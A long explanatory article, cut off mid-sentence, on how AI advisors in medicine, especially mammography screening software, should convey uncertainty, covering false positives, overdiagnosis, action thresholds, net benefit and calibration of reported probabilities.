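# How an AI Advisor Should Convey Uncertainty When Its Output Can Trigger Risky Interventions

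## What can follow when an AI system flags a finding?

An AI advisor is any AI system whose output informs a decision by a person or institution. In medicine, the term covers software that marks suspicious areas on a scan, programs that score a patient's risk of disease, and chatbots that answer health questions. All of them are sometimes wrong. A false alarm can send a healthy person for tests, drugs or surgery that bring only harm, and a miss can leave a sick person untreated. These errors are rarely equally harmful, so an advisor has to convey its uncertainty in a way that accounts for what people will do in response. Breast screening is the best example because researchers have spent decades tracking what happens to women after a suspicious mammogram.

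### From a mark on a scan to a needle

The National Cancer Institute's *Breast Cancer Screening (PDQ®)* defines screening as looking for signs of disease before a person has symptoms. Suppose a healthy 52-year-old woman has a routine mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts), and the AI software marks a small dense patch on the left side. A radiologist looks at the patch, cannot dismiss it, and recalls her for further tests.

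Those tests start with more imaging, often ultrasound or close-up X-ray views. The radiologist then grades the result on BI-RADS, a standard scale that ties each category to a probability of cancer and a recommended action. Category 3, "probably benign", means a probability of at most 2% and normally leads to another scan in six months. Category 4A means a probability above 2% and up to 10%, and usually leads to a biopsy. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces most avoidable monitoring and most benign biopsies to these two categories. Doctors usually take a biopsy with a needle, but sometimes a surgeon removes the tissue in an open operation. If the pathologist finds cancer, treatment usually includes surgery.

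Every step can cause harm. A recall worries the woman, takes up her time and often costs her money. Six-month monitoring prolongs all of this and adds some radiation exposure. A needle biopsy can cause pain, bleeding and infection. Wang and colleagues report infection in 4–6% of open surgical biopsies and a haematoma (a pool of blood in the tissue) in 2–10%.

Further imaging clears most women who are recalled after a mammogram but don't have cancer. *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* (Ho, Bissell and colleagues, 2022) analyzed nearly three million mammograms from 903,495 women at 126 US facilities. The study counted a recall as a false positive if no cancer diagnosis followed within a year and before the next screen. With standard digital mammography, 9.0% of examinations led to a false-positive recall, 2.1% to false-positive advice to return in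 six months, and 1.2% to false-positive advice to have a biopsy. So for every 100 women recalled without having cancer, radiologists asked about 23 to come back in six months and advised about 13 to have a biopsy. Further imaging cleared the rest.

### What a flag means in numbers

Suppose an AI system reads images from 10,000 women, 60 of whom have breast cancer (a prevalence of 0.6%). It flags 90% of the women who have cancer (its sensitivity) and does not flag 96% of the women who don't (its specificity). In this simplified example, the clinic offers every flagged woman a biopsy.

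| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 54 | 398 | 452 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 9,542 | 9,548 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

Of the 452 flagged women, 54 have cancer, or about 12%. That share is the positive predictive value, and it is the number that matters to a woman holding a recall letter. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

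The result surprises many people, since both accuracy figures are at least 90%. It happens because healthy women outnumber women with cancer by 166 to 1, so the 4% of healthy women who are wrongly flagged far outnumber the 90% of women with cancer who are correctly flagged. If the same software screened 10,000 women of whom 500 had cancer, perhaps at a clinic for women with lumps, it would flag 450 true and 380 false cases, for a positive predictive value of 54%. An advisor that reports "suspicious" in both settings is using the same word for very different chances of cancer.

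Human-read programs show a similar spread. Ho and colleagues cite figures showing that US clinics recall 12% of women who have digital screening mammograms and find cancer in only 4.4% of those recalled. *The impact of the BreastScreen NSW transition from film to digital mammography* reports 59.8 recalls and 52.6 false positives per 1,000 digital screens in New South Wales, so about 12% of recalls found cancer, almost exactly the figure in the example. English clinics referred 68,664 women for further checks in 2023–24 and found cancer in 16,677 of them, or 24%, according to Healthcare Management's *NHS England data reveals record breast screening level*. Policy explains part of the difference. Wang and colleagues put target recall rates at roughly 3–7% in organized European programs and 10–12% in US practice. England also screens every three years from age 50, so there are more cancers to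 find at each visit. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026) reports 9.0 cancers per 1,000 women screened in 2024–25.

The rule in the example sends more women to biopsy than real practice does. If further imaging cleared the 398 women with false alarms at the same rate as in the US data, about 53 of them would be advised to have a biopsy. The simple rule is still useful because it ties the flag directly to a risky follow-up. A 12% chance of cancer justifies a biopsy only if it is above the action threshold, the probability of disease above which the expected benefit of the follow-up exceeds its expected harm.

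### What false alarms cost

Even a small chance of a false positive at each visit adds up over repeated visits. Ho and colleagues estimated that after ten years of annual digital mammography, 56.3% of women would have had at least one false-positive recall and 11.7% at least one false-positive biopsy recommendation. With screening every two years, the estimates fell to 38.1% and 6.7%. Tomosynthesis, a newer three-dimensional form of mammography, somewhat lowered the chance of a false-positive recall but barely changed the chance of a false-positive biopsy recommendation. Breast density made more difference than the type of mammography. Among women in their forties who had annual tomosynthesis, the ten-year chance of a false-positive recall was 31% for those with almost entirely fatty breasts and 67% for those with extremely dense ones.

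European figures are lower. *Long-term risk of screen-detected and interval breast cancer after false-positive results* cites a 20% chance of any false positive over ten screens, one every two years. *Benefits and harms of mammography screening*, a 2015 review, cites UK data in which 2.3% of women with a false positive had a lumpectomy, an operation to remove the suspicious tissue. That is 76 women per 100,000 screened in a single round. A long wait to be cleared is much more common. According to the same review, only 64% of women with false positives had been declared free of cancer after six months, about 90% after a year, and all of them only after two years.

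Researchers disagree about how long the distress lasts. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* reports two European studies that found worse psychosocial effects three years after a false positive than after a normal result, and a US study in which the extra anxiety had gone within a year. The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. In *Quality of life following a false positive mammogram*, Gram, Lund and Slenker (1990) interviewed 126 Norwegian women with false positives 18 months after screening. Anxiety about breast cancer was more than twice as common among them as among women with normal results (29% against 13%), yet the two groups reported the same overall quality of life. Most looked back on the episode as a minor stress, but 5% described it as the worst thing that had ever happened to them. Of the 30 who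 had a biopsy, eight had breast pain and ten had reduced sexual sensitivity. The study is old and small, but it suggests that averages can hide serious harm to a few women.

Women are also less likely to return for screening after a false alarm. *False-Positive Results and Return to Screening Mammography* (Miglioretti, 2024) describes a study of more than 3.5 million US mammograms. After a normal result, 77% of women came back for screening within 30 months. The share was 67% after a false-positive biopsy recommendation, 61% after advice to return in six months, and 56% when women got that six-month advice twice in a row. A recall that ended with extra imaging lowered the return rate by only about two percentage points, according to The ASCO Post's *Effect of False Positives on Adherence to Subsequent Breast Cancer Screening*. The drop was therefore larger after advice to return in six months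 than after a biopsy recommendation. The reason is unclear, and some women may have counted the six-month scan as their next screen. But the results suggest that "probably fine, let's check again later" can discourage women from returning, even though it sounds reassuring.

Women who skip screening after a false positive have more reason than most to attend. In a Swedish cohort of almost half a million, *Breast Cancer Incidence After a False-Positive Mammography Result* found that 11.3% of women with a false positive developed breast cancer within 20 years, compared with 7.3% of the others. Many women do return, though. *Subsequent attendance in a breast cancer screening program after a false-positive result* (Squillace, Pizzi and colleagues, 2021) found that 80.2% of women with a false positive in Bologna attended the next round.

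### Finding a cancer that would have done no harm

In overdiagnosis, unlike in a false alarm, the woman has the disease, and the pathologist confirms it, but it would never have harmed her. This happens when a tumor does not progress, or grows so slowly that she would have died of something else before noticing it. Nobody can tell from the biopsy which women are overdiagnosed, so they generally get treatment.

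Researchers cannot observe overdiagnosis directly, so they have to infer it. *Estimation of Breast Cancer Overdiagnosis in a U.S. Breast Screening Cohort* (Ryser, Lange and colleagues, 2022) combined a model of tumor growth, fitted to the screening histories of 35,986 women, with death rates from other causes. For women screened every two years from age 50 to 74, it estimated that 15.4% of cancers found by screening were overdiagnosed, with a plausible range of 9.4% to 26.5%. The share rose from 11.5% at the first screen to 23.6% at the last, mostly because older women are more likely to die of other causes before the cancer would have caused symptoms.

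Other methods give larger estimates. One compares how many cancers are found in screened and unscreened women and treats the excess as overdiagnosis. I.M. Matters' *Breast cancer overdiagnosis common among older women* (2023) describes a study that found 4.9 cancers per 100 screened women aged 75 to 84 and 2.6 per 100 unscreened women, so 47% of the cancers in the screened group were potentially overdiagnosed. Ryser and colleagues argue that such comparisons usually overstate overdiagnosis. The uncertainty is greatest for ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, which makes up about a quarter of the breast cancers found in countries with screening. *Influence of follow-up, screening age, interval, and compliance on overdiagnosis* reports published estimates of its overdiagnosis ranging from 20% to 91%.

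When an AI advisor flags an overdiagnosed cancer, accuracy statistics count the flag as a success. If the 15.4% estimate held in the running example, about eight of the 54 true positives would be women whom the flag had harmed. A more sensitive system could score better on every standard accuracy measure while harming more women in this way.

### What misses cost

The example's reader misses six cancers. Real mammography probably misses a larger share. Ryser and colleagues estimated its sensitivity at 81%, so it misses nearly one in five of the cancers already present. Doctors diagnose some of these as interval cancers, which are found after a normal screening result and before the next round.

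A missed tumor is not always fatal. In the same model, the average time between the start of a progressive tumor and its first symptoms was 6.6 years, long enough for another mammogram or two to catch many such tumors, and missing a harmless tumor spares the woman treatment. But aggressive cancers are the most likely to cause symptoms before the next mammogram. Misses jeopardize the benefit of screening, which Wang and colleagues estimate to be a 20–30% reduction in breast cancer deaths.

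Reducing misses usually means accepting more false alarms, as one trial of breast cancer screening shows. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, offering an additional MRI scan to women with extremely dense breasts and a normal mammogram lowered interval cancers from about 5.0 to 2.5 per 1,000 screens. *Screening for Breast Cancer* (Henderson, Webber and colleagues, 2024) reports that the additional MRI also led to 80 more false-positive recalls and 63 more biopsies per 1,000 women. That is roughly 32 false recalls for each interval cancer avoided.

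In a European survey of 1,018 women, described in *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening*, over 60% were prepared to accept a 20% false-positive rate for a 3% chance of detecting cancer. However, that chance is three times what an English screening visit offers, and the question concerned unnecessary appointments. Overdiagnosis is harder to weigh against lives saved, and estimates of it differ. *Benefits and harms of breast cancer screening* estimates 1.25 overdiagnosed women for each breast cancer death avoided, and also cites a European working group whose figures imply about 0.5.

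### Four kinds of advisor and what each can output

An image reader is only one sort of AI advisor. The others work from different information and set off different follow-ups.

| Kind of AI advisor | Works from | Follow-up it can set off | What silence looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image reader | A mammogram, CT scan or photograph | Recall, more imaging, biopsy | No mark on the image |
| Patient-monitoring alert | Pulse, blood pressure, laboratory results | Bedside check, blood tests, antibiotics, intensive care | No alarm |
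| Risk score | Age, medical history, earlier tests | Earlier or extra screening, preventive drugs | No flag in the patient's record |
| Chatbot | Whatever the user types or uploads | Emergency visit, appointment, starting or stopping a drug | An answer that omits the danger |

These differences affect how much harm errors can do. A monitoring system can raise many false alarms because it checks patients repeatedly. One that checked every patient hourly with 96% specificity would raise about one false alarm per healthy patient per day. A chatbot may reach the patient directly, without a clinician in between like the radiologist in the mammogram case.

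Any of these systems can state a probability, such as "12% chance of cancer". This leaves the decision to the reader and is useful only if the number is calibrated, meaning that about 12% of the cases given that figure do have cancer. A system can also give a category or a recommendation. Categories are quicker to act on but lose information. BI-RADS 4A, for example, covers both a woman at 3% and a woman at 10%. Clinicians seem divided about which they want. *Primary Care Provider Preferences Regarding Artificial Intelligence in Point-of-Care Cancer Screening* (Ahluwalia, Schapira and colleagues, 2025) offered 99 US primary care clinicians a choice between a five-year cancer probability, a recommended time until the next test, and advice to screen now or wait for the usual date. The recommended time was the most popular, chosen by 52% for colonoscopy but only 39% for mammography and 37% for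 lung scans. The ranking is tentative because only 14% of the clinicians approached responded, and most of those were from one hospital.

A system may instead abstain, which means withholding a prediction on a case. If it also hands the case to a person, it defers, and that person knows the question is still open. When a system simply outputs nothing, people can't tell whether the question is open. An unmarked mammogram might mean that the software rated the scan as low risk, that its estimate fell just short of the cutoff, or that it never processed the file.

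People still draw conclusions when the AI doesn't flag anything, and act on them, often with good reason. In the running example, a woman's chance of cancer is 1 in 167 before the scan and about 1 in 1,600 if the AI doesn't flag her. A radiologist who knows this may well spend less time on her images. Some screening programs build this inference into their workflow. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported screening, about 90% of examinations went to a single radiologist. Wang and colleagues also describe a simulation in which no human read 60–80% of mammograms. Under such a scheme, fewer people would look at the six missed cancers than if the clinic had never installed the software.

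The cutoff for flagging therefore also determines how much risk an unmarked scan can carry. If the system marks only scans with at least a 10% chance of cancer, a woman at 9% and a woman at 0.01% both get unmarked scans. Unless the system reports the difference another way, both go home with a normal result.

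## How likely must a disease be before a risky follow-up is worth it?

In the running example, a woman who is flagged has a 12% chance of breast cancer. Whether that justifies a biopsy depends on how much a biopsy helps a woman who has cancer and how much it harms a woman who doesn't. In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer showed how to combine this benefit and harm into a single number, the action threshold.

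### Deriving the threshold

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate the derivation. It starts from utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is for the patient, in any unit, such as months of healthy life. If p is the probability of disease, then

expected utility with the follow-up = p × U(follow-up, disease) + (1 − p) × U(follow-up, no disease)

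expected utility without it = p × U(no follow-up, disease) + (1 − p) × U(no follow-up, no disease).

Call the benefit B: how much better off a person with the disease is with the follow-up than without it. Call the harm H: how much worse off a healthy person is with the follow-up than without it. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves p × B − (1 − p) × H. The follow-up is worth it when this is positive, and it equals zero at

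action threshold = H ÷ (H + B).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H. A doctor who thinks missing a cancer is 49 times as bad as doing a needless biopsy should have a threshold of 1 ÷ (1 + 49), or 2%, which means doing up to 50 biopsies to find one cancer. If a miss is only nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%.

Sometimes both the benefit (B) and the harm (H) can be estimated from mortality figures. In *Clinical decision theory*, Habbema (1995) gives the example of a patient who may have a clot in a deep vein. Habbema estimates that an untreated clot kills 10% of patients and that anticoagulant drugs reduce this to 2%, but that the drugs also cause fatal bleeding in 1% of patients who had no clot. So B is 8 percentage points, H is 1, and the threshold is one in nine, or 11.1%. Rough figures can be enough. A doctor who knows only that the benefit is between 5 and 15 times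 the harm can put the threshold between about 6% and 17%, which is precise enough to rule out treatment for a patient with a 3% chance of disease and to justify it for one with a 40% chance.

Many risk scores predict a future event rather than detect a disease the patient already has. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and gives 1% of users a serious side effect. If the heart attack and the side effect are equally bad, the drug is worth taking only when the risk of a heart attack is above 10%, because at 10% it lowers that risk by one percentage point, which equals the risk of the side effect. If the drug lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. Djulbegovic and colleagues recommend calculating the threshold this way, as harm divided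 by relative risk reduction, whenever the event that defines the disease is also the one the treatment should prevent, because the usual formula would count that event twice.

*What Is the Optimal Threshold at Which to Recommend Breast Biopsy?* (Burnside, Chhatwal and Alagoz, 2012) traces the 2% threshold to studies of a few specific mammogram findings that proved to be cancer less than 2% of the time. Radiologists then applied the figure to all other findings. To check it, Burnside and colleagues built a model that chose each year between a biopsy and another annual mammogram, whichever gave the woman more quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health). The best threshold was 2% for women aged 42 to 75, 1% for younger women, and 3–5% for older women, who have fewer years to gain. The model counted a biopsy as a loss of two weeks of life for a 40-year-old, and more for older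 women. By the simple formula, a 2% threshold for a woman in her early forties therefore implies that finding her cancer now is worth about 98 weeks of life, or nearly two years, which is a value a doctor can agree or disagree with.

### When the follow-up is another test

Pauker and Kassirer's first formula assumes that the doctor has no more tests to order. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), they added a test, which creates two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and base treatment on the result.

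Habbema applies this to venography, an X-ray of the veins, assuming that it always gives the right answer but kills 0.2% of patients. If a clot is unlikely, the alternative to testing is to do nothing, so testing is worthwhile when 8% × p is more than 0.2%, which means p is above 2.5%. If a clot is very likely, the alternative is to treat without testing, so testing is worthwhile only if it is likely enough to spare the patient needless drugs. This requires 1% × (1 − p) to be more than 0.2%, which means p is below 80%.

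A riskier test narrows the middle zone from both sides. If venography killed 0.4% of patients, the thresholds would be 5% and 60%. If it killed about 0.9%, they would meet at 11.1%, the original treatment threshold, so no patient should have the test. An unreliable test also narrows the zone, because its results are less often worth acting on.

A flagged mammogram can lead to several follow-ups, each with its own threshold. An ultrasound does little harm, so it is worth doing even when cancer is unlikely. A biopsy needs a higher probability of cancer, and surgery a much higher one. A 12% chance justifies an ultrasound but not removing a breast. If the threshold for a biopsy is 2%, a 12% chance also justifies a biopsy, unless the ultrasound lowers that chance.

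### Scoring an AI system by its net benefit

The same threshold can be used to score an AI system by the good it does. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced the method in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). It rests on a quantity called net benefit:

net benefit = [true positives − false positives × threshold ÷ (1 − threshold)] ÷ number of people tested.

At a 2% threshold the multiplier is 2 ÷ 98, or 1 ÷ 49, so 49 needless biopsies offset the benefit of finding one cancer. Per 10,000 women, the AI in the running example finds 54 cancers and raises 398 false alarms. Its net benefit is 54 − (398 ÷ 49), or about 46 true positives per 10,000 women, which is as good as finding 46 cancers with no needless biopsies.

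| Action threshold | Needless biopsies that cancel out one cancer found | Net true positives per 10,000: biopsy flagged women | Net true positives per 10,000: biopsy everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 50 | −40 |
| 2% | 49 | 46 | −143 |
| 5% | 19 | 33 | −463 |
| 10% | 9 | 10 | −1,044 |
| About 12% | 7.4 | 0 | −1,289 |
| 15% | 5.7 | −16 | −1,694 |

A decision curve plots these scores against the threshold. Biopsying no one always scores zero, so the AI is worth using only at thresholds where it scores above zero and higher than biopsying everyone. The AI's score reaches zero at a threshold of about 12%, its positive predictive value, because biopsying the women it flags then does as much harm as good. Biopsying everyone scores higher than the AI only at thresholds below about 0.06%, the chance of cancer in a woman the AI doesn't flag.

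The score is negative at 15% because the cutoff is fixed. If the AI reported calibrated probabilities, the clinic could biopsy only the women whose probability is 15% or more, and the score would not fall below zero.

Biopsying everyone makes no sense in screening, but it is a serious option where the disease is common. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical group of 100 men with high levels of PSA, a blood protein that can indicate prostate cancer, 25 of whom have high-grade cancer. Using a new marker to choose whom to biopsy would reduce the number of biopsies from 100 to 72 but miss three of the cancers. The paper compares the two options by net benefit, which is the number of cancers found minus a penalty for unnecessary biopsies. The penalty depends on the threshold, the lowest risk of cancer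 at which a man would choose a biopsy. At a 10% threshold, the net benefit per 100 men is 16.7 for biopsying everyone and 16.4 for using the marker. At 20%, it is 6.3 for biopsying everyone and 9.5 for the marker. The two options are equal near 11%, so the marker helps only men who are fairly reluctant to have a biopsy. Readers could not work this out from the marker's sensitivity (88%) and specificity (33%) alone.

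If the test itself is a burden, the score should include that burden. To estimate it, Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many people a doctor would test, at most, to find one case if the test were perfect. If a doctor would order at most 30 MRI scans to find one high-grade prostate cancer, the score should drop by a thirtieth of a true positive for each scan.

### How overdiagnosis raises the threshold

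Net benefit, as calculated above, counts overdiagnosed cancers as successes. If a share o of detected cancers are overdiagnosed and treating one does harm T, the benefit term falls from B to (1 − o) × B − o × T. Ryser and colleagues estimated o at 15.4% in a model of US screening. If B is worth 49 needless biopsies and T is as bad as 20, which is a guess, the benefit falls from 49 to about 38 and the threshold rises from 2% to about 2.5%.

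That is a modest change, but for ductal carcinoma in situ the effect could be decisive. If 20% of cases are overdiagnosed, the low end of published estimates, the threshold would be 2.8%. Above 71%, which is still within the published range, the benefit term becomes negative, and no probability of disease would justify the biopsy. In Burnside and colleagues' model, the threshold also rose with the share of in situ cancers, even though the model left out the harms of treatment. The benefit also shrinks if treatment sometimes fails, a possibility that *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic* (2017) includes in the formula.

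Alternatively, an analyst can keep the same threshold and count overdiagnosed cancers as false positives. Reclassifying eight of the AI's 54 true positives this way lowers its net benefit from 46 to 38 at a 2% threshold, and from 10 to about 1 at 10%. Vickers and colleagues do something similar for prostate cancer by counting only high-grade tumors as disease. The AI must then estimate the probability of dangerous cancer, because a probability of any cancer shouldn't be compared with a threshold for dangerous cancer.

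### What waiting is worth

The calculations so far compare a biopsy now with doing nothing. Often the woman could have another scan in six months instead. The decision then depends on the harm of the delay, which may be far smaller than the harm of never finding the cancer.

Suppose that waiting for a second scan loses a tenth of the benefit of finding a cancer, and that the scan catches every cancer and spares 80% of healthy women a biopsy. A biopsy now is better than waiting only if p × 0.1 × B is more than (1 − p) × 0.8 × H. With B at 49 times H, p must be above 14%. If waiting lost half the benefit, p would have to be above only about 3%. These inputs are invented and leave out the worry of waiting, but they show how much the threshold depends on how fast the tumor might grow.

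Economists call the chance to act later a real option. Delaney (2021), in *A Decision Rule for Determining the Optimal Transplant Listing Window*, applies the idea to heart transplants for people born with a single working ventricle. Waiting has value because the operation is irreversible, its outcome is uncertain, and the doctor may learn more in the meantime. But the patient may become too ill for surgery while waiting. In Delaney's model, the faster a patient is declining, the earlier the doctor should put them on the transplant list.

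The wound from a needle biopsy usually heals, so irreversibility matters little in deciding whether to do one. It matters much more for thyroid surgery, which can injure a nerve and leave the patient on hormone replacement for life (Yildirim, Tekcan Sanli and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted ACR TI-RADS and Bethesda-like Risk Prediction*).

*Operational research techniques applied throughout cancer care services* describes a model of mammography decisions whose best policy had fewer biopsies and fewer follow-up scans than radiologists recommended, so the findings above don't mean that doctors should order more repeat scans. Waiting works only if the woman comes back, and US women were less likely to return for screening after advice to have a scan in six months. For women who already have breast symptoms, *Quantifying patient preferences for symptomatic breast clinic referral*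 concluded that watchful waiting could be an acceptable alternative to immediate referral, but called for a randomized trial.

### Who should set the exchange rate?

Data can show how often a biopsy causes an infection, but someone has to judge how many infections are worth one early diagnosis.

Clinicians usually choose this threshold, and they differ. In an example from a 2016 paper by Vickers and colleagues, a urologist uses a threshold of about 10% for prostate biopsy and says some colleagues would go as low as 6%. The urologist argues that nobody should go below 5%, because that is roughly the rate of high-grade cancer among all 70-year-olds and close to the 4% risk of infection from the biopsy. Few patients would refuse a biopsy if their risk were above 20%. Yet *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram*, which tests a prostate model based on MRI and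 PSA, evaluates thresholds of 20%, 25% and 30%. Raising the threshold from 25% to 30% spared 21 more men a biopsy, but six of them had significant cancer. That is 2.5 needless biopsies avoided per cancer missed, a trade-off many patients would surely refuse. The study warns against treating its thresholds as universal.

Patients have the best claim to decide, since both harms fall on them. Djulbegovic and colleagues add to the formula a weight for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. In the heart-drug example, someone who dreads the side effect twice as much as a heart attack has a threshold of 20% instead of 10%. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* has physicians rate, from 0 to 100, how much they would regret failing to give a necessary treatment, then compares this with their regret over giving an unnecessary one to derive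 a threshold. But a screening program can't interview every woman before it reads her scan, so it needs a default threshold.

Youden's index, a common default for choosing a cutoff, implicitly sets how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. It picks the cutoff with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, which is mathematically the same as maximizing net benefit with the threshold set to the prevalence of the disease. In the running example, it would treat a miss as 166 times as bad as a false alarm. Pamova, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds*, started from this index when they studied three AI mammography services used in Moscow, with scans from 663,606 patients. In the Moscow data, where radiologists had rated 2.9% of cases as suspicious or worse, the ratio would be 33.

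With Pamova and colleagues' own method, the highest sensitivity among the services rose from 72% to 99%, while the lowest specificity fell from 75% to 48%. An AI with 48% specificity flags more than half of healthy women. It is hard to say how many false alarms the method accepts for each extra case it finds, because it changes the standard formula and in one step subtracts true negatives, which are correct results.

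Any product with a fixed cutoff builds in an exchange rate between missed disease and false alarms, and developers can set that rate without anyone noticing. The thyroid AI tested by Yildirim and colleagues reports only risk categories, never a probability, so users can't apply their own threshold. Among 52 nodules that surgeons had removed, 23 were malignant. The AI caught 18 of these with 10 false alarms, and the more accurate of two radiologists caught 21 with 18 false alarms. Preferring the AI means accepting three more missed cancers to avoid eight false alarms, which makes sense only if the chance of cancer must be above 27% before follow-up is worthwhile. If 20% of nodules were malignant, which is more typical of such cases, that threshold would be about 11%. The sample is small, and the difference in missed cancers could be due to chance.

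The most defensible arrangement is for the developer to supply a probability and the screening program to publish a default threshold that patients can adjust with their doctors.

### Should the AI shade its output?

Even people who agree on how to weigh a missed disease against an unnecessary follow-up disagree about how the AI should use that trade-off. Some want the AI to report its actual probability estimate, with the harms affecting only the threshold for follow-up. Others want the alert itself to account for the harms, because they think busy users won't do the arithmetic.

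Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, support reporting honest probabilities. They argue that decisions should compare the patient's risk of a bad outcome with a threshold justified by the consequences, and that an AI discards that risk when it reports only its most likely label. The main danger of shading a probability to reflect possible harms is counting those harms twice. Suppose an AI multiplies the odds of cancer by five because misses are so harmful, and a radiologist then applies the usual 2% threshold, which already treats a miss as 49 times as bad as a needless biopsy. As a result, without anyone having chosen to, the clinic treats a miss as 245 times as bad and offers biopsies to women with a true risk as low as 0.4%.

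Shading a predicted risk downward can be worse. In their 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every predicted risk by ten. The model would still rank patients equally well, so the area under the curve, a standard accuracy measure, would not change. But a man with a 40% risk of aggressive cancer would be told 4% and decline a biopsy. A shaded number also can't suit every decision based on it, because an ultrasound, a biopsy and an operation have different risk thresholds.

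A probability alone may not help. In *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*, Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018) randomized 79 anesthesia physicians in Utrecht, who treated more than 12,000 surgical patients. Half the physicians saw each patient's predicted risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery. They prescribed more preventive drugs than the others, but their patients were no less likely to be sick. In a second study, the researchers added a treatment recommendation to the probability, and both prescribing and patient outcomes improved. This study was weaker because it only compared periods before and after the change, and 34 of its 42 physicians had taken part in the first trial and knew its results. Anti-nausea drugs are also much less risky than surgery. Still, the large improvement suggests that people find a recommendation easier to use than a probability.

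Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, offer more direct support for shading. They modeled how people take up AI advice and used the model to adjust the confidence the AI displayed. Showing the AI as more confident than it was improved people's final answers in four tasks. The study measured the accuracy and confidence of those answers, not the harm done by different errors, so it shows that shading can correct for how people use advice but provides little evidence about unequal harms. By contrast, *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that overconfident and underconfident AI both worsened joint decisions, because people relied on the AI too much or too little. Disclosing the miscalibration did not improve the results. An adjustment tuned to one group of users could easily fail with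 another, or with the same group once they learn about it.

The Utrecht result is often the best argument for building harms into alerts, but it doesn't support altering the probability, because the physicians in the second study saw the same kind of risk estimate as before, with advice added. Some clinicians would resist even the advice. In *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, they worried about alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alarms when there are too many, and did not want software to replace their judgment.

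This evidence suggests that an AI advisor should report the probability unaltered and apply the exchange rate in a separate recommendation. A mammography alert could read "3% chance of cancer; this program offers a biopsy above 2%". A hurried radiologist can follow the recommendation without calculating anything, and a woman who particularly dreads biopsies can see that her risk is only just above the threshold.

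## What should the reported probability mean, and when can it be trusted?

An alert that reads "3% chance of cancer; this program offers a biopsy above 2%" helps only if about 3% of the women who receive it have cancer. If only 1% do, the program is doing biopsies that its own threshold rules out. If 10% do, some women are declining biopsies on false information.

### Calibration and its limits

An AI advisor is calibrated if, for every probability p that it reports,

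P(disease | reported probability = p) = p.

Of 1,000 women given a 3% probability of cancer, about 30 should have it. The 3% describes the group, since each woman either has cancer or doesn't.

A calibrated probability can still be useless. Suppose a program ignores the scans and gives every woman in the running example a 0.6% chance of cancer. This figure is calibrated, because 60 of the 10,000 women do have cancer, but nobody reaches a 2% threshold and the clinic finds no cancers. Software that gave 12% to the 452 flagged women and 0.06% to the rest would be just as well calibrated and far more useful, because it separates women who probably need a biopsy from women who don't. Statisticians call this ability discrimination and usually measure it by the area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without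 it. A model can discriminate very well while all its probabilities are wrong, as in the earlier example of dividing every risk by ten.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels of calibration. It illustrates them with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumor is malignant, using data from 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumor. Mean calibration, the loosest level, requires only that the average prediction match the overall share with the disease. ADNEX failed this test because there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. Weak calibration also requires the predictions to have the right spread. An overconfident model, for example, gives too many probabilities near 0% and 100%. ADNEX's spread was about right. Moderate calibration is the definition given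 above. Strong calibration requires the probabilities to be right for every combination of patient characteristics, which Van Calster and colleagues consider unachievable in practice. The program that gives everyone 0.6% is moderately calibrated but not strongly, because its estimate is wrong for both older and younger women.

The advisor also needs to define the event that its probability refers to. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography AI on scans from 115,973 women in the UK. The AI flagged 91% of cancers when the researchers counted only those that screening had found at the time, but 54% when they counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months. A "12% chance of cancer" could therefore mean the chance that screening finds cancer now or the chance that cancer is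 diagnosed within 39 months.

Sometimes even the reference diagnosis depends on expert judgment. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) gives the example of myeloma, a blood cancer diagnosed partly by the share of plasma cells in the bone marrow. Experts disagree about borderline cells, and labeling each cell by majority vote removes that disagreement from the training data. An AI trained on such labels estimates how likely experts are to label a cell as a plasma cell, which isn't quite the same as how likely it is to be one.

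### Measuring calibration

A calibration plot shows the reported probability on the horizontal axis and the observed share of patients with the disease on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. Analysts draw the plot by sorting patients into groups, often ten of equal size, or by fitting a smooth curve. ADNEX's curve lay above the diagonal at nearly every reported probability, which means the model understated the risk. Van Calster and colleagues treat the plot, with confidence intervals, as the main tool because a single summary number doesn't show when a model overstates some risks and understates others.

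The best-known summary is the Brier score, the average of

(reported probability − outcome)²,

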